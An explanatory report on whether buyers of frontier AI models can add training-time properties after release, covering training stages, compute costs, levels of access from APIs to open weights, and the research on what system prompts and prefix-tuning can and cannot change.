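# Whether buyers can add training-time properties to a frontier AI model after release

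## What is decided when a frontier model is trained

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. A few companies train these models, and nearly everyone else buys access to a finished model or to a product that runs on one. Some buyers want more, such as a city housing office that has written down how its staff should treat tenants and now asks for a model "trained on our principles". Vendors will offer it a model already trained on data and rules of conduct that someone else chose.

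The developer is the company that trained the model. An integrator may have built a product on it, and the buyer purchases and uses the model or the product. A training-time property is anything that is true of a model because of how the developer trained it. One example is constitutional training, which shapes the model using a written account of the values and conduct the developer wants (a constitution). Another is native multimodality, which means the model learned from several kinds of data, such as text, images and sound, together from the start. Whether a buyer can still get such a property after release depends partly on when the developer settled it and what it would cost to redo the training.

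### Pretraining, midtraining and post-training

A language model is a neural network, in effect a long calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. During training, software repeatedly compares the network's output with the desired output and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. The developer can save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at any point in this process.

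Pretraining comes first and usually takes longest. The model learns to predict what comes next in vast amounts of general data. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but does not yet behave like an assistant.

Before training starts, the developer has to settle the architecture, which covers how many layers the network has, how they connect, and which kinds of input it can take in. The developer also has to choose the tokenizer, the fixed vocabulary of pieces, called tokens, into which software cuts everything the model reads or writes. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models only on chess, with a vocabulary of 81 tokens. Each move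 takes four tokens, for the piece, the square it leaves, the square it reaches and a flag for special cases such as castling or check. The models run through possible continuations before they commit to a move, but nobody could ask them for advice on a tenancy, because the request can't be written in those tokens. A frontier model's vocabulary is far larger, but a model with no way to take in sound is similarly unable to process a recording. Engineers can attach an image or sound component to a finished language model, a method called late fusion, but this requires altering the network and training it further.

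The choice of pretraining data also fixes most of what the model knows. Bengio and colleagues describe teams that filter out harmful content and duplicates, balance topics and languages, remove dangerous knowledge, reduce copyright and privacy violations, and document where the data came from. The 375-billion-parameter model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), an open-source model family, was trained on about 15.1 trillion tokens in two phases. Changing the data mixture between the phases took extra work even for its developers, who had to gradually raise the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) again over 1,000 steps so that the model would stabilise on the new data.

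Midtraining follows, in the same prediction format but on selected documents and for a shorter time. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical recipe, used for a pair of Japanese models. Each model trained on about 1.26 trillion further tokens, with half the sampling weight on the original pretraining mixture and half on a chosen corpus heavy in code, mathematics and reasoning. During this stage the developers also increased the amount of text the models could handle at once from 4,096 tokens to 65,536, roughly from a few letters to a whole case file. Midtraining therefore determines specialised skills and working length. Keeping some old material in the mix guards against forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during further training. For this reason, the experiments in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reserved 20%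 of the midtraining budget for problems of the kind the model had already trained on.

Someone other than the developer can midtrain an open-weight model, since anyone can download and retrain its weights. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) did so with three such models of 12 to 110 billion parameters. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, did it commercially. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company continued pretraining Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Moonshot AI, on a large, mostly code dataset before later training stages.

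Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns from examples of the wanted responses. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts, people or software score them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. During post-training, the developer determines most of how the model behaves with users, including when it refuses, how readily it admits doubt, and whose instructions it follows when two conflict. Training a base model to hold a conversation can take relatively little data. In the *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* experiments, it took about 100 million tokens of example conversations, while pretraining the largest *K2-Horizon* model took about 150,000 times as many tokens.

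What post-training can achieve depends heavily on pretraining. Shen and colleagues pretrained chess models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on worked lines of play, and then ran RL on puzzles where software could check every move. They could predict fairly accurately how well a model would solve puzzles after a given amount of RL from how well it predicted human moves after pretraining. Models pretrained for longer also improved faster during RL, and the researchers found the same pattern in a language model they trained on mathematical text. When the total training budget was small, it was best to use nearly all of it for pretraining. As the budget grew, the best share for RL rose, from 5% to 32% for a 20-million-parameter model.

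These models are much smaller than frontier models, so the percentages may not carry over, but the direction of the effect probably does. Cursor gave a 30-billion-parameter model three different amounts of continued pretraining on code and found that the improvement carried through to its results after RL. So, at least for skills, a buyer who pays for later training on a weak base should expect less than from the same training on a strong one.

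### What training costs

Developers measure training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. A simple rule gives the total for a run:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training on one token takes about six operations per parameter. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to correct the weights takes the other four. This rule covers midtraining as well as pretraining, and *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL* uses it that way. The paper counts an RL token as taking five-thirds as much compute as a midtraining token, since the model has to generate its attempts before it can learn from them.

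Kimi K2, the predecessor of Cursor's base model, is a convenient example because Moonshot released both its base and post-trained checkpoints (*Kimi K2 Technical Report*, 2025). The model uses only part of its network for each token, so the estimate of training compute counts only active parameters. A vendor's guide to the Kimi models gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens (Digital Applied, 2026). Training compute was therefore about 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion, or 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

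The compute cost of a training run is its total FLOP divided by the number of operations a chip actually performs in an hour, multiplied by the chip's hourly rent. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that pretraining uses 15 to 35% of a chip's peak speed and that a chip rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Under those assumptions, Kimi K2's pretraining would have cost between $4 million and $17 million.

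Frontier training runs cost far more. The largest known run in Epoch AI's summary of its research is xAI's Grok 4, at roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 170 times the figure for Kimi K2. Epoch AI puts its cost at $490 million, based on an estimated 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips at around $2 an hour. The estimate relies on public statements by xAI, which Epoch AI says are often vague. Grok 4 dates from 2025, and newer runs may well have cost more without outsiders knowing. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's database up to July 2026 and still puts the most expensive run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) had expected the largest runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

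A final training run is the last step of a longer and more expensive development process. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which about $500 million, or 9.6%, went to the final training runs of all the models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. The totals are approximate because they come from documents OpenAI had shown to investors, which included projections for the last quarter. The split was similar at two much smaller Chinese developers, where final runs accounted for 22.6% of spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Budgets have since grown a good deal. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, though that includes running models for customers as well as training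 them.

Suppose the housing office asks a developer to repeat pretraining with one ingredient changed. The developer would not have to repeat the search, so the relevant cost is that of a final run, which almost no customer could afford. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports, from the company's prospectus, that about 250 organisations spend $10 million or more a year with Anthropic. At $10 million a year, a customer would need 49 years to match the cost of one Grok 4 training run. A few customers are exceptions in principle, since Anthropic's five largest together accounted for about a quarter of its revenue, which was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026.

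Besides costing money, training a new base model ties up chips that the developer could otherwise use to train its next model or serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5's final run occupied between 40,000 and 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. The developer must also repeat midtraining, post-training and safety testing, because the earlier results apply only to the old weights.

Post-training choices are cheaper to revisit because the base model doesn't have to be retrained. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says that until recently most language models got about 100 times more compute in pretraining than in post-training, and illustrates this with rough figures for GPT-4.5 of $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training. Developers can also post-train the same base model many times. The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis reports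 that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all on the base model of GPT-4o. If so, OpenAI released several generations of flagship products without revisiting its pretraining decisions, which suggests it would probably be reluctant to revisit them for a customer.

The compute gap between pretraining and post-training has narrowed since developers began using large-scale RL to teach models to reason, and for some products it has reversed. Cursor's Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the Kimi base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Cursor says its own additional training and RL made up 85% of the compute for the next version, Composer 2.5. Post-training therefore doesn't always take less compute than pretraining. However, that training gave the models competitive coding skill, and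 changing how a model addresses tenants may need far less. The lasting difference between the two stages is that a developer can redo post-training without redoing pretraining, but not the reverse. Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and plans to use ten times the total compute.

### Four kinds of training-time property

"Trained on our principles" can mean several things, and a buyer who does not distinguish them may pay for the wrong one. A capability is something the model can do. A disposition is something it tends to do without being told to. Durability is how well a capability or disposition holds up under pressure and further training. Training history is a fact about the training that produced the model. The table breaks down two requests from the housing office by these four categories.

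| Kind of property | "Trained on our principles" | "Trained on images as well as text" |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Can tell which of the office's rules applies to a tenant's question | Can read a figure off a scanned rent statement |
| Disposition | Admits when it does not know what a tenant is entitled to, without an instruction to do so | Checks the scan before answering, where it could have guessed from the covering letter |
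| Durability | Still admits it after the office has fine-tuned the model on old case files | Still reads scans after further training on text alone |
| Training history | The developer used these principles in training | The model learned from images and text together from the start of pretraining |

Capability and disposition are hard to separate in practice. Shen and colleagues measured how often their chess models solved a puzzle on a single attempt and how often at least one of 16 attempts succeeded. RL raised the single-attempt score substantially, but in the larger models the 16-attempt score stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly. Much of the gain therefore came from the models doing regularly what they could already do occasionally. On hard puzzles, RL also brought out correct moves that had been almost absent before, and it reinforced some wrong ones. A buyer who sees a model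 fail once therefore learns something about its tendencies but little about its abilities.

Whether someone can add a capability, a disposition or durability to a model after release is an empirical question. The definitions of these properties don't rule it out, and the answer may vary by property and method.

Buyers cannot change a model's training history after release. Suppose the housing office requires a model "trained only on licensed data", but the developer pretrained its model partly on books it had no licence for. The office can pay for further training on licensed text, but the model will still have been trained on the unlicensed books. Removing every trace of the books from the model's answers would not help either, because the requirement concerns the training data. The office would need a different model that had been trained only on licensed data.

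If the office fine-tunes a model on its principles, it may fairly use the looser phrase "trained on our principles" for the new checkpoint, since that describes the office's own training. It does not explain how the original model acquired the rest of its behavior. If the office wanted a model shaped by its principles from early in training, it still does not have one.

A buyer also cannot reliably infer a model's training history from its behaviour. Users of Composer 2 noticed references to Kimi and pressed Cursor, which then confirmed that the model was based on Kimi. Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, Anthropic's model. Denain and Wu consider this very weak evidence that Z.ai trained on Claude's outputs, because a model could pick up the same habit from AI-written text on the web. They cite no statement from Z.ai comparable to Cursor's confirmation.

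### Three senses of "add"

The word "add" also needs defining. In its weakest sense, a buyer has added a property once the behaviour appears. For example, the housing office asks the modified model what a tenant is entitled to, in questions much like those used to train it, and the model says when it does not know the answer. A vendor's prepared demonstration is enough to show this.

A stronger sense requires that the behaviour generalise to situations unlike those in the teaching material. Suppose the office has the model fill in a benefits form with a box for an amount that nobody has worked out. No tenant has asked a question, and no training example covered forms. A model that has only picked up a way of answering questions may put a plausible number in the box. Testing for generalisation requires keeping the test cases separate from the training cases, which is easy to do strictly in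 chess. Shen and colleagues made sure that no board position in their test puzzles had occurred in the pretraining games or the training puzzles, so a model could not succeed by remembering the position. Their models solved many of the new puzzles, but rarely solved any from the hardest of the five difficulty levels.

In the most demanding sense, the property must also survive both pressure in use and further training. A tenant may insist over twenty messages that the model must know the figure, or claim that a supervisor has approved a guess. The office may also fine-tune the model later on old case files to teach it local procedure, and if the staff who wrote those files sometimes guessed at entitlements, the model may learn to guess too. A disposition could withstand the tenant's pressure and still be lost in fine-tuning. A buyer who adds a behaviour in either of the two weaker senses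 has the capability or the disposition, but does not yet know how durable it is.

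## What access a buyer can get to the model

The access a supplier grants determines what the housing office can change about the model. With the lowest level of access, ordinary use, the office sends text to the model and receives text back. Beyond that, a supplier may fine-tune the model on the office's examples, let the office start from a checkpoint saved partway through training, publish the weights for anyone to download, or train a new model to order.

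### Use through an interface

Nearly every developer sells use of its models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's computers. Customers pay by the token, at a higher rate for text the model generates than for text they send. On 1 December 2026, OpenAI charged $2 per million tokens sent and $10 per million generated for GPT-6.2 Sol, and $0.10 and $0.50 for GPT-6 Luna, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026).

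If tenants ask the office 100,000 questions a year, and the office sends 3,000 tokens of rules with each question and gets 500 tokens back, it would pay about $1,100 a year for GPT-6.2 Sol or $55 for GPT-6 Luna. The real bill would be somewhat higher, because these models generate reasoning text before they answer and the customer pays for that too.

With this access, the office can write a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's messages), supply documents for the model to consult, and check the answers with other software. The weights stay unchanged, and the developer decides how long to keep the model running. In *Deprecations*, its running list of retiring models, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and shuts down on 11 December 2026. OpenAI will not redirect requests to a newer model, so software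 that still calls GPT-5 will get an error. An office that adopted GPT-5 on its first day had sixteen months before it needed to repeat its tests on a different model.

### Hosted fine-tuning

In hosted fine-tuning, the customer uploads training examples, the developer trains a private version of the model on them, and the customer uses that version through the API without ever holding the weights. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of ten examples and recommends starting with 50 good ones. The housing office could begin with 50 questions from tenants and the answers its best staff would give. Some developers also offer direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers, or RL with a scoring rule that the customer supplies. None of these methods gives the model a new kind of input.

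OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July it shut out customers that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Nobody will be able to start a new training job after 6 January 2027.

OpenAI explained its decision in an email to customers, which Sawers (2026) quotes in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*. It said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 are much better at following instructions and formats, that prompting is now cheaper and faster, and that it sees fewer uses that need fine-tuning. This explanation is plausible for customers who mainly wanted a consistent format or tone. It is less relevant to a buyer who wants a disposition to last, because it doesn't address whether one would hold when users push against it. Sawers also quotes Laurie Voss of Arize, a company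 that sells AI monitoring tools, who gave a slightly different account. Voss sees a few firms, including Cursor, training models more than ever, while everyone else works on the prompts, tools and tests around the model.

Customers can keep using a tuned model until OpenAI retires its base model. In a May thread on OpenAI's forum, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* (2026), one customer asked whether the money spent on a tuned GPT-4.1 mini would be wasted. Another replied that the GPT-4.1 series had no shutdown date yet and that OpenAI would probably give six months' notice.

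On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini would shut down on 14 January 2027, along with every version tuned from them. A customer who tunes one of these models on the last permitted day can use the result for about a week. OpenAI had scheduled tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini for removal on 23 October. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) notes that owners of tuned models have no OpenAI base model left to repeat the training on. They can still take their training examples to another supplier.

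Microsoft sells OpenAI's models separately, through its Foundry platform, and has kept tuning open for longer than OpenAI has. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on the Foundry blog, offered current customers further training on both models. It also recalled Microsoft's 2025 announcement that tuned models could keep running after their base model was retired. For an organisation with a tuned GPT-4o, the choice of reseller may therefore matter more than the choice of model.

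As of May 2026, the newest OpenAI model that Microsoft's *Fine-tuning* listed for customers to train was GPT-5, and they could train it only with RL on text. Microsoft (2026) moved this option out of preview at the end of that month. Customers still need approval, and *Reinforcement fine-tuning* says access is by invitation. The service pauses a job once training and scoring have cost $5,000, and the customer can then stop or continue without a further limit. A housing office could afford a $5,000 run if Microsoft gave it access.

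Sawers reported in May 2026 that Google still offered managed fine-tuning of its Gemini models through Vertex AI, its cloud platform for machine learning, and that customers could still tune Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service. The Claude offer may be very limited, since in November 2025 the only Claude model open to tuning was Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024. The lists of models open to tuning change within months, so a buyer who hears that a company "offers fine-tuning" should ask which model it means and when that model will be retired.

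### Intermediate checkpoints

Hosted fine-tuning usually starts from a finished assistant. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, lets customers start earlier with Nova Forge, an "open training" service it launched in December 2025 (Amazon, 2025). Customers get checkpoints of Amazon's Nova models from pretraining, midtraining and post-training. They add their own data at the stage they choose and mix it with data that Amazon has selected. At launch, customers started with Nova 2 Lite, according to ITPro's *Want to build your own frontier AI model?*.

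In *Your Data, Optimized Models for your business at lower costs*, AWS matches the starting point to the amount of data a customer has. Customers with large volumes of ordinary text start from the pretrained checkpoint, where AWS says the model learns new subjects most readily. Those with less text start in midtraining, with smaller adjustments to the weights. Customers can then run SFT on example answers, followed by RL. During RL, Amazon's training software can send the model's attempts to the customer's own systems for scoring. The housing office, for instance, could connect its benefits calculator and reward the model when its figure matches the calculator's.

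Mixing in Amazon's data is probably the most valuable part. A model trained only on case files risks forgetting what it learned earlier, and few customers have enough good general text to prevent this. If the housing office has 50,000 case files of 2,000 tokens each, it has 100 million tokens. The Japanese LLM-jp-4 models were each trained on more than 12,000 times as many in midtraining. Amazon's data can make up the difference, but the office's principles would then be a very small part of the training data.

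Press reports at the launch put the subscription at $100,000 a year. According to AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge*, customers see the price and request a subscription in the company's online console. Customers who use its large-scale training system also set up their own cluster of machines, so they presumably pay for computing on top of the subscription. AWS tells customers that the models they build belong to them and stay in their own AWS accounts. However, according to eWeek's *Here's Everything AWS Announced at re:Invent 2025* (2025), the drawback is that customers can't take the models off Amazon.

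AWS promotes the service with customer testimonials. The chipmaker GlobalFoundries says its customised Nova 2 Lite beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 20 percentage points on one measure of code generation and 16 on another. Nimbus Therapeutics, a drug company, says its model beat Claude Sonnet 4 by 20 to 50% in predicting the properties of molecules. These claims come from a sales page, and they compare performance on narrow tasks with that of general models that have since been replaced. They also don't show how much starting from an early checkpoint helped, since Nimbus credits its result to supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning. On the same page, AWS says that Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model, also beat two Claude models on an energy company's task after fine-tuning on 86,000 of the company's examples.

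The French developer Mistral launched a comparable service, Mistral Forge, in March 2026. It also covers pretraining on a customer's documents, post-training and RL. Mistral aims it at organisations that want to keep the finished model on their own infrastructure, which would suit a buyer unwilling to depend on Amazon. That buyer would need a written agreement that sets a price and grants the right to run the model elsewhere.

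### Downloadable weights

Buyers can retrain an open-weight model without asking its developer. Amazon released one such model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026. It has 1.1 trillion parameters, of which 55 billion are active for each token. According to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*, the licence lets anyone run, fine-tune, modify and redistribute the model, including commercially, within an acceptable use policy.

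The buyer can update all the weights or use LoRA, a cheaper method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. It can also continue pretraining on new documents, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5, or alter the network. Ergo reads only text, so an office that wanted it to read scanned rent statements would have to add an image component by late fusion. Nobody can withdraw a copy the buyer has already downloaded. But the weights usually come without the original training data, so the buyer has to find its own general text to guard against the model forgetting what it learned before.

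The training itself can cost very little. Under the rule from the previous section, training Ergo on the office's 100 million tokens takes 6 × 55 billion × 100 million, or about 3.3 × 10^19 FLOP. That much compute costs less than $200 at the chip speeds and rental prices that Denain and Wu assume. Preparing the data, repeating failed runs and paying the engineers would cost far more.

Running the modified model is the larger expense. According to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*, even the most compressed version needs at least four of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and the full version needs 16. Four chips at $3 an hour each, the top of Denain and Wu's range, cost about $105,000 a year, and chips this new probably rent for more. ITPro's *AWS unveils Amazon Ergo, a new open-weight AI model* (2026) lists the unmodified model on Bedrock at $1 per million tokens sent and $3 per million written. At that rate,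 answering the office's 100,000 questions would cost about $450. The standard model is cheaper because many customers share it, while an office with its own version pays for the chips even when no tenant is asking anything. The office could spend less by switching the chips off at night or by choosing a model the size of Qwen3-14B, which fits on one chip.

Buyers who choose open weights also give up some capability. Business Standard reports that on Amazon's own software engineering test, Ergo beat GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro but scored below two newer closed models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Amazon also claims that Ergo ranks first among American open-weight models on seven coding benchmarks, which matters to a public body that can't use a Chinese model.

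But Amazon built its own test from tasks in its businesses, and Kimi beat Ergo on three public coding benchmarks. None of these scores measures how honestly a model answers a tenant, so the office would still need to run its own comparison.

The OpenAI models that customers can still tune are older than GPT-5.5, the model Ergo beat on Amazon's test. GPT-5, the newest one on Microsoft's list, dates from August 2025, and GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025. The most capable models are behind closed APIs, which is enough for a buyer who only needs prompts. But a buyer who needs to change the weights can probably start from a more capable model by downloading one than by tuning an old OpenAI model.

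### A commissioned model

Only a buyer who commissions a model from the start can choose its architecture, tokenizer and pretraining data. Nova Forge customers inherit all of those decisions from Amazon, although AWS advertises the service as a way for organisations to build "their own frontier models". If the housing office needs a model trained only on licensed data, Nova Forge will not provide it unless Amazon's own data met that condition.

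Developers negotiate custom pretraining case by case, and the buyer would have to pay for the full training run, staff and experiments. Cursor can justify training from scratch with SpaceXAI because its product depends on the model. The housing office would do better to search for an existing model with the training history it needs.

| Level of access | Example in late 2026 | Approximate price | Changes the buyer can make | What stays fixed |
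|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use through an interface | GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 per million tokens sent, $10 per million written | System prompt, documents, surrounding software | All weights |
| Hosted fine-tuning | GPT-5 through Microsoft, by invitation | Jobs pause at $5,000 | Style, task skill and some dispositions, through examples or scoring | Kinds of input, earlier training, retirement date |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Amazon Nova Forge | Reported at $100,000 a year, with computing probably extra | The above, plus new knowledge from documents added in pretraining or midtraining | Architecture, tokenizer, data already used; possibly the host |
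| Downloadable weights | Amazon Ergo, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo's weights are free; running a private copy costs about $105,000 a year or more | Any further training, added image or sound components, permanent storage of a version | Training history |
| Commissioned model | Negotiated with a developer | Millions to hundreds of millions of dollars | Everything, including architecture and pretraining data | Nothing until training starts |

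## What a system prompt can add

The simplest way for the housing office to change a model's behaviour is to write its principles into the system prompt. This needs only ordinary API access, and the office can revise the text whenever its policies change.

### What a prompt changes

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers of calculation. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, some layers use attention, which blends information from earlier tokens into each position and gives more weight to those most relevant to that position. The system prompt supplies some of those earlier tokens, so it changes the calculations behind every word of the answer. For example, an instruction to admit doubt can make "I don't know" a more likely continuation than a guessed figure.

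A system prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so another department that calls the same model without the office's prompt gets the original behaviour. A prompt also can't make the model accept a new kind of input.

The difference also affects whether a buyer can call the added instructions an AI constitution. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) defines an AI constitution partly by whether developers train it into the model. This definition covers the documents Anthropic and OpenAI publish but excludes xAI's raw system prompts. If a contract requires constitutional training, a system prompt doesn't meet that requirement, however well the model behaves.

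### The case for prompting

The best argument for prompting is that post-training may mostly select among abilities a model already has. If so, a prompt might make the same selection without any training. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment (here, training it to act as a good assistant) teaches it which formats to use with people.

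LIMA fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on just 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens, with no reinforcement learning. Crowd workers compared the resulting model's answers to 300 prompts with those of leading models. They rated its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time, and equal to or better than those of an OpenAI model trained on human feedback 65% of the time. The paper showed that a little training can be enough, but not that a buyer can skip training, because its method still changed the model's weights.

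In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) skipped fine-tuning. They first had the chat version of Meta's Llama 2 answer 1,000 questions, and checked which token the base model would have picked at each point. The base model's top choice matched the chat model's token 77.7% of the time, and the chat model's token was among the base model's top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the mismatches involved stylistic words such as "However" and "Thank", or refusals and safety warnings.

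The team then wrote URIAL, a fixed prompt of 1,011 tokens with general instructions and three example exchanges, and placed it before each question to a base model. OpenAI's models graded the answers from 1 to 5. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 averaged 3.33 with a minimal prompt and 4.74 with URIAL, slightly above the 4.67 for Meta's chat version. The 7-billion-parameter model improved from 2.90 to 4.33, but its chat version scored 4.47. Lin and colleagues did not recommend replacing post-training everywhere, because they expected coding, mathematics and interactive agents to still need it.

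Later results were less favourable. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) tested URIAL on more base models, using a benchmark with follow-up questions. On the first question, URIAL matched the official tuned version for only two models, both from the original study. It did significantly worse on the follow-up, perhaps because each of its examples contains only one exchange. This is a serious weakness for a housing office, since tenants usually ask more than one question.

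Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that scores in mathematics, coding and reasoning kept improving predictably as they added fine-tuning examples. If post-training taught only a format, it should stop helping early, so they called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification".

Part of this dispute is about what "superficial" means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced the word with a quantity:

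task complexity, given a model = length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score using that model

The program can contain a compressed prompt, compressed training examples or new weights. Nobody can compute the shortest program's length exactly, so the researchers searched for short programs and reported upper bounds. On school mathematics problems, a 4,358-bit program, smaller than a short email, raised the base model Olmo3 32B to 72.2% accuracy. None of the base models they tested had scored above 29.6% without such a program. Prompts worked best at the very shortest lengths, but their gains were modest. Larger gains required training data or new weights.

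The same experiments help explain why prompts work so well on finished assistants. As a base model, the smaller Olmo3 7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best mathematics score. After post-training, anything beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference. Its post-training had included data for this test, which may explain some of the drop. Still, a buyer's short prompt probably depends heavily on the developer's post-training.

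More recently, *Represented but misread* (2026) intervened on internal activity in models before and after post-training. The models' representation of a text fitted the hypothesis, but post-training changed how they used it to answer. In some models, less of the information was also available at the point where the answer begins. So the hypothesis holds up reasonably well for stored knowledge, but post-training does more than select a format.

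### Why a prompt can bring out a skill but struggle to create one

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, looked for a mathematical limit on prompting. They studied prefix-tuning, which places optimised lists of numbers, instead of words, before the input at every layer. Every ordinary prompt has an equivalent prefix, so anything a prefix cannot do is also beyond a prompt. Within a single attention layer, they showed that:

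attention to a word, with prefix = original attention × (1 − share taken by the prefix)

Suppose a layer gives 60% of its attention to "$400" and 30% to "tenant". If a prefix takes half the attention, the shares fall to 30% and 15%, and the amount still gets twice as much as the tenant. The prefix can't reverse that order, as fine-tuning could. Its only other effect is to push the layer's output in a direction that doesn't depend on the user's words. With p as the share of attention the prefix takes, a prefix of length one gives:

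new output = (1 − p) × original output + p × fixed vector from the prefix

That push can still be useful because later parts of the network can use it as a signal for which task to perform. Petrov and colleagues demonstrated this on very small transformers. They trained one to sort digits in ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy, and then tried to make it sort in descending order. Full fine-tuning reached 85% accuracy, while a prefix stayed at 0%.

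Another model had learned four tasks with no indication of which applied: sorting digits in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding one to each, and adding two to each. It got each task right about a quarter of the time. A prefix for the wanted task raised accuracy to at least 90%. With a deeper model, a prefix achieved 93% accuracy on a new combination, sorting the digits and adding one to each. Accuracy was only 1% on replacing each digit with the number of times it appeared, which required a skill the model had never learned.

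The limit is less strict in a deep network, since changing one layer's output changes what the next layer attends to. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) found that prefixes significantly altered attention patterns in real language models yet still performed badly, so fixed attention probably doesn't fully explain the poor performance. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) treats a prompt as evidence about which situation from pretraining the model is facing. On this account, prompting works when the target task is close enough to those situations, and other tasks require changing the weights.

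*Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) later proved a seemingly opposite result, that a single attention layer with suitable fixed weights can approximate any continuous function to any accuracy, given the right prefix. The prefix works like a table of sample inputs and their answers. A new input attends most to the samples nearest to it, and the layer returns a blend of their answers.

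Both results can be true because the table method never changes how the user's words attend to each other. It only uses how they attend to the prefix, and the weights must already have the form that makes this lookup work. The sorting model's weights did not have that form, so a prefix could not make it sort the other way.

The method is also extremely expensive. In his thesis, Petrov (2025), in *Universal In-context Approximation*, gives a prefix length that is enough for an error of ε:

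sufficient prefix length grows as (1/ε)^(10 + 14m + 4m²)

Here m is the number of dimensions of the input space. At m = 8, the smallest case the proof covers, halving the error multiplies the prefix length given by the formula by 2^378, or roughly 10^114. Shorter prefixes may suffice, since nobody has shown that the formula gives the minimum length. Petrov leaves open whether models trained on internet data have the required property.

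Other proofs have the same gap between what is possible and what a customer can do. *Ask, and it shall be given* shows that a single finite transformer exists that can compute any computable function when given the right prompt. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, steer even an untrained attention layer to approximate a broad class of functions. But their prompts are lists of numbers calculated separately for each function, and an ordinary text API accepts only tokens. For the housing office, the 2023 experiments are the better guide. A frontier model's training has already included tenancy rules, polite refusals and admissions of doubt, so a prompt can plausibly combine them.

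### How well models keep to a system prompt

A model won't necessarily use an ability every time the prompt requires it. *Reflect* (2026) put a constitution in the prompt of three models and graded their answers against each principle from 1 to 5, counting a 1 or 2 as a violation. On one set of requests, the violation rate was 4.0% for a Mistral model, 7.7% for a GPT model and 47.3% for a Claude model. On another set, the rates were 13.8%, 10.4% and 16.9%. Having the model review its own answer reduced the 47.3% rate to 13.3%. Results can vary widely with the model and the requests, so the housing office can't rely on a vendor's results with another customer.

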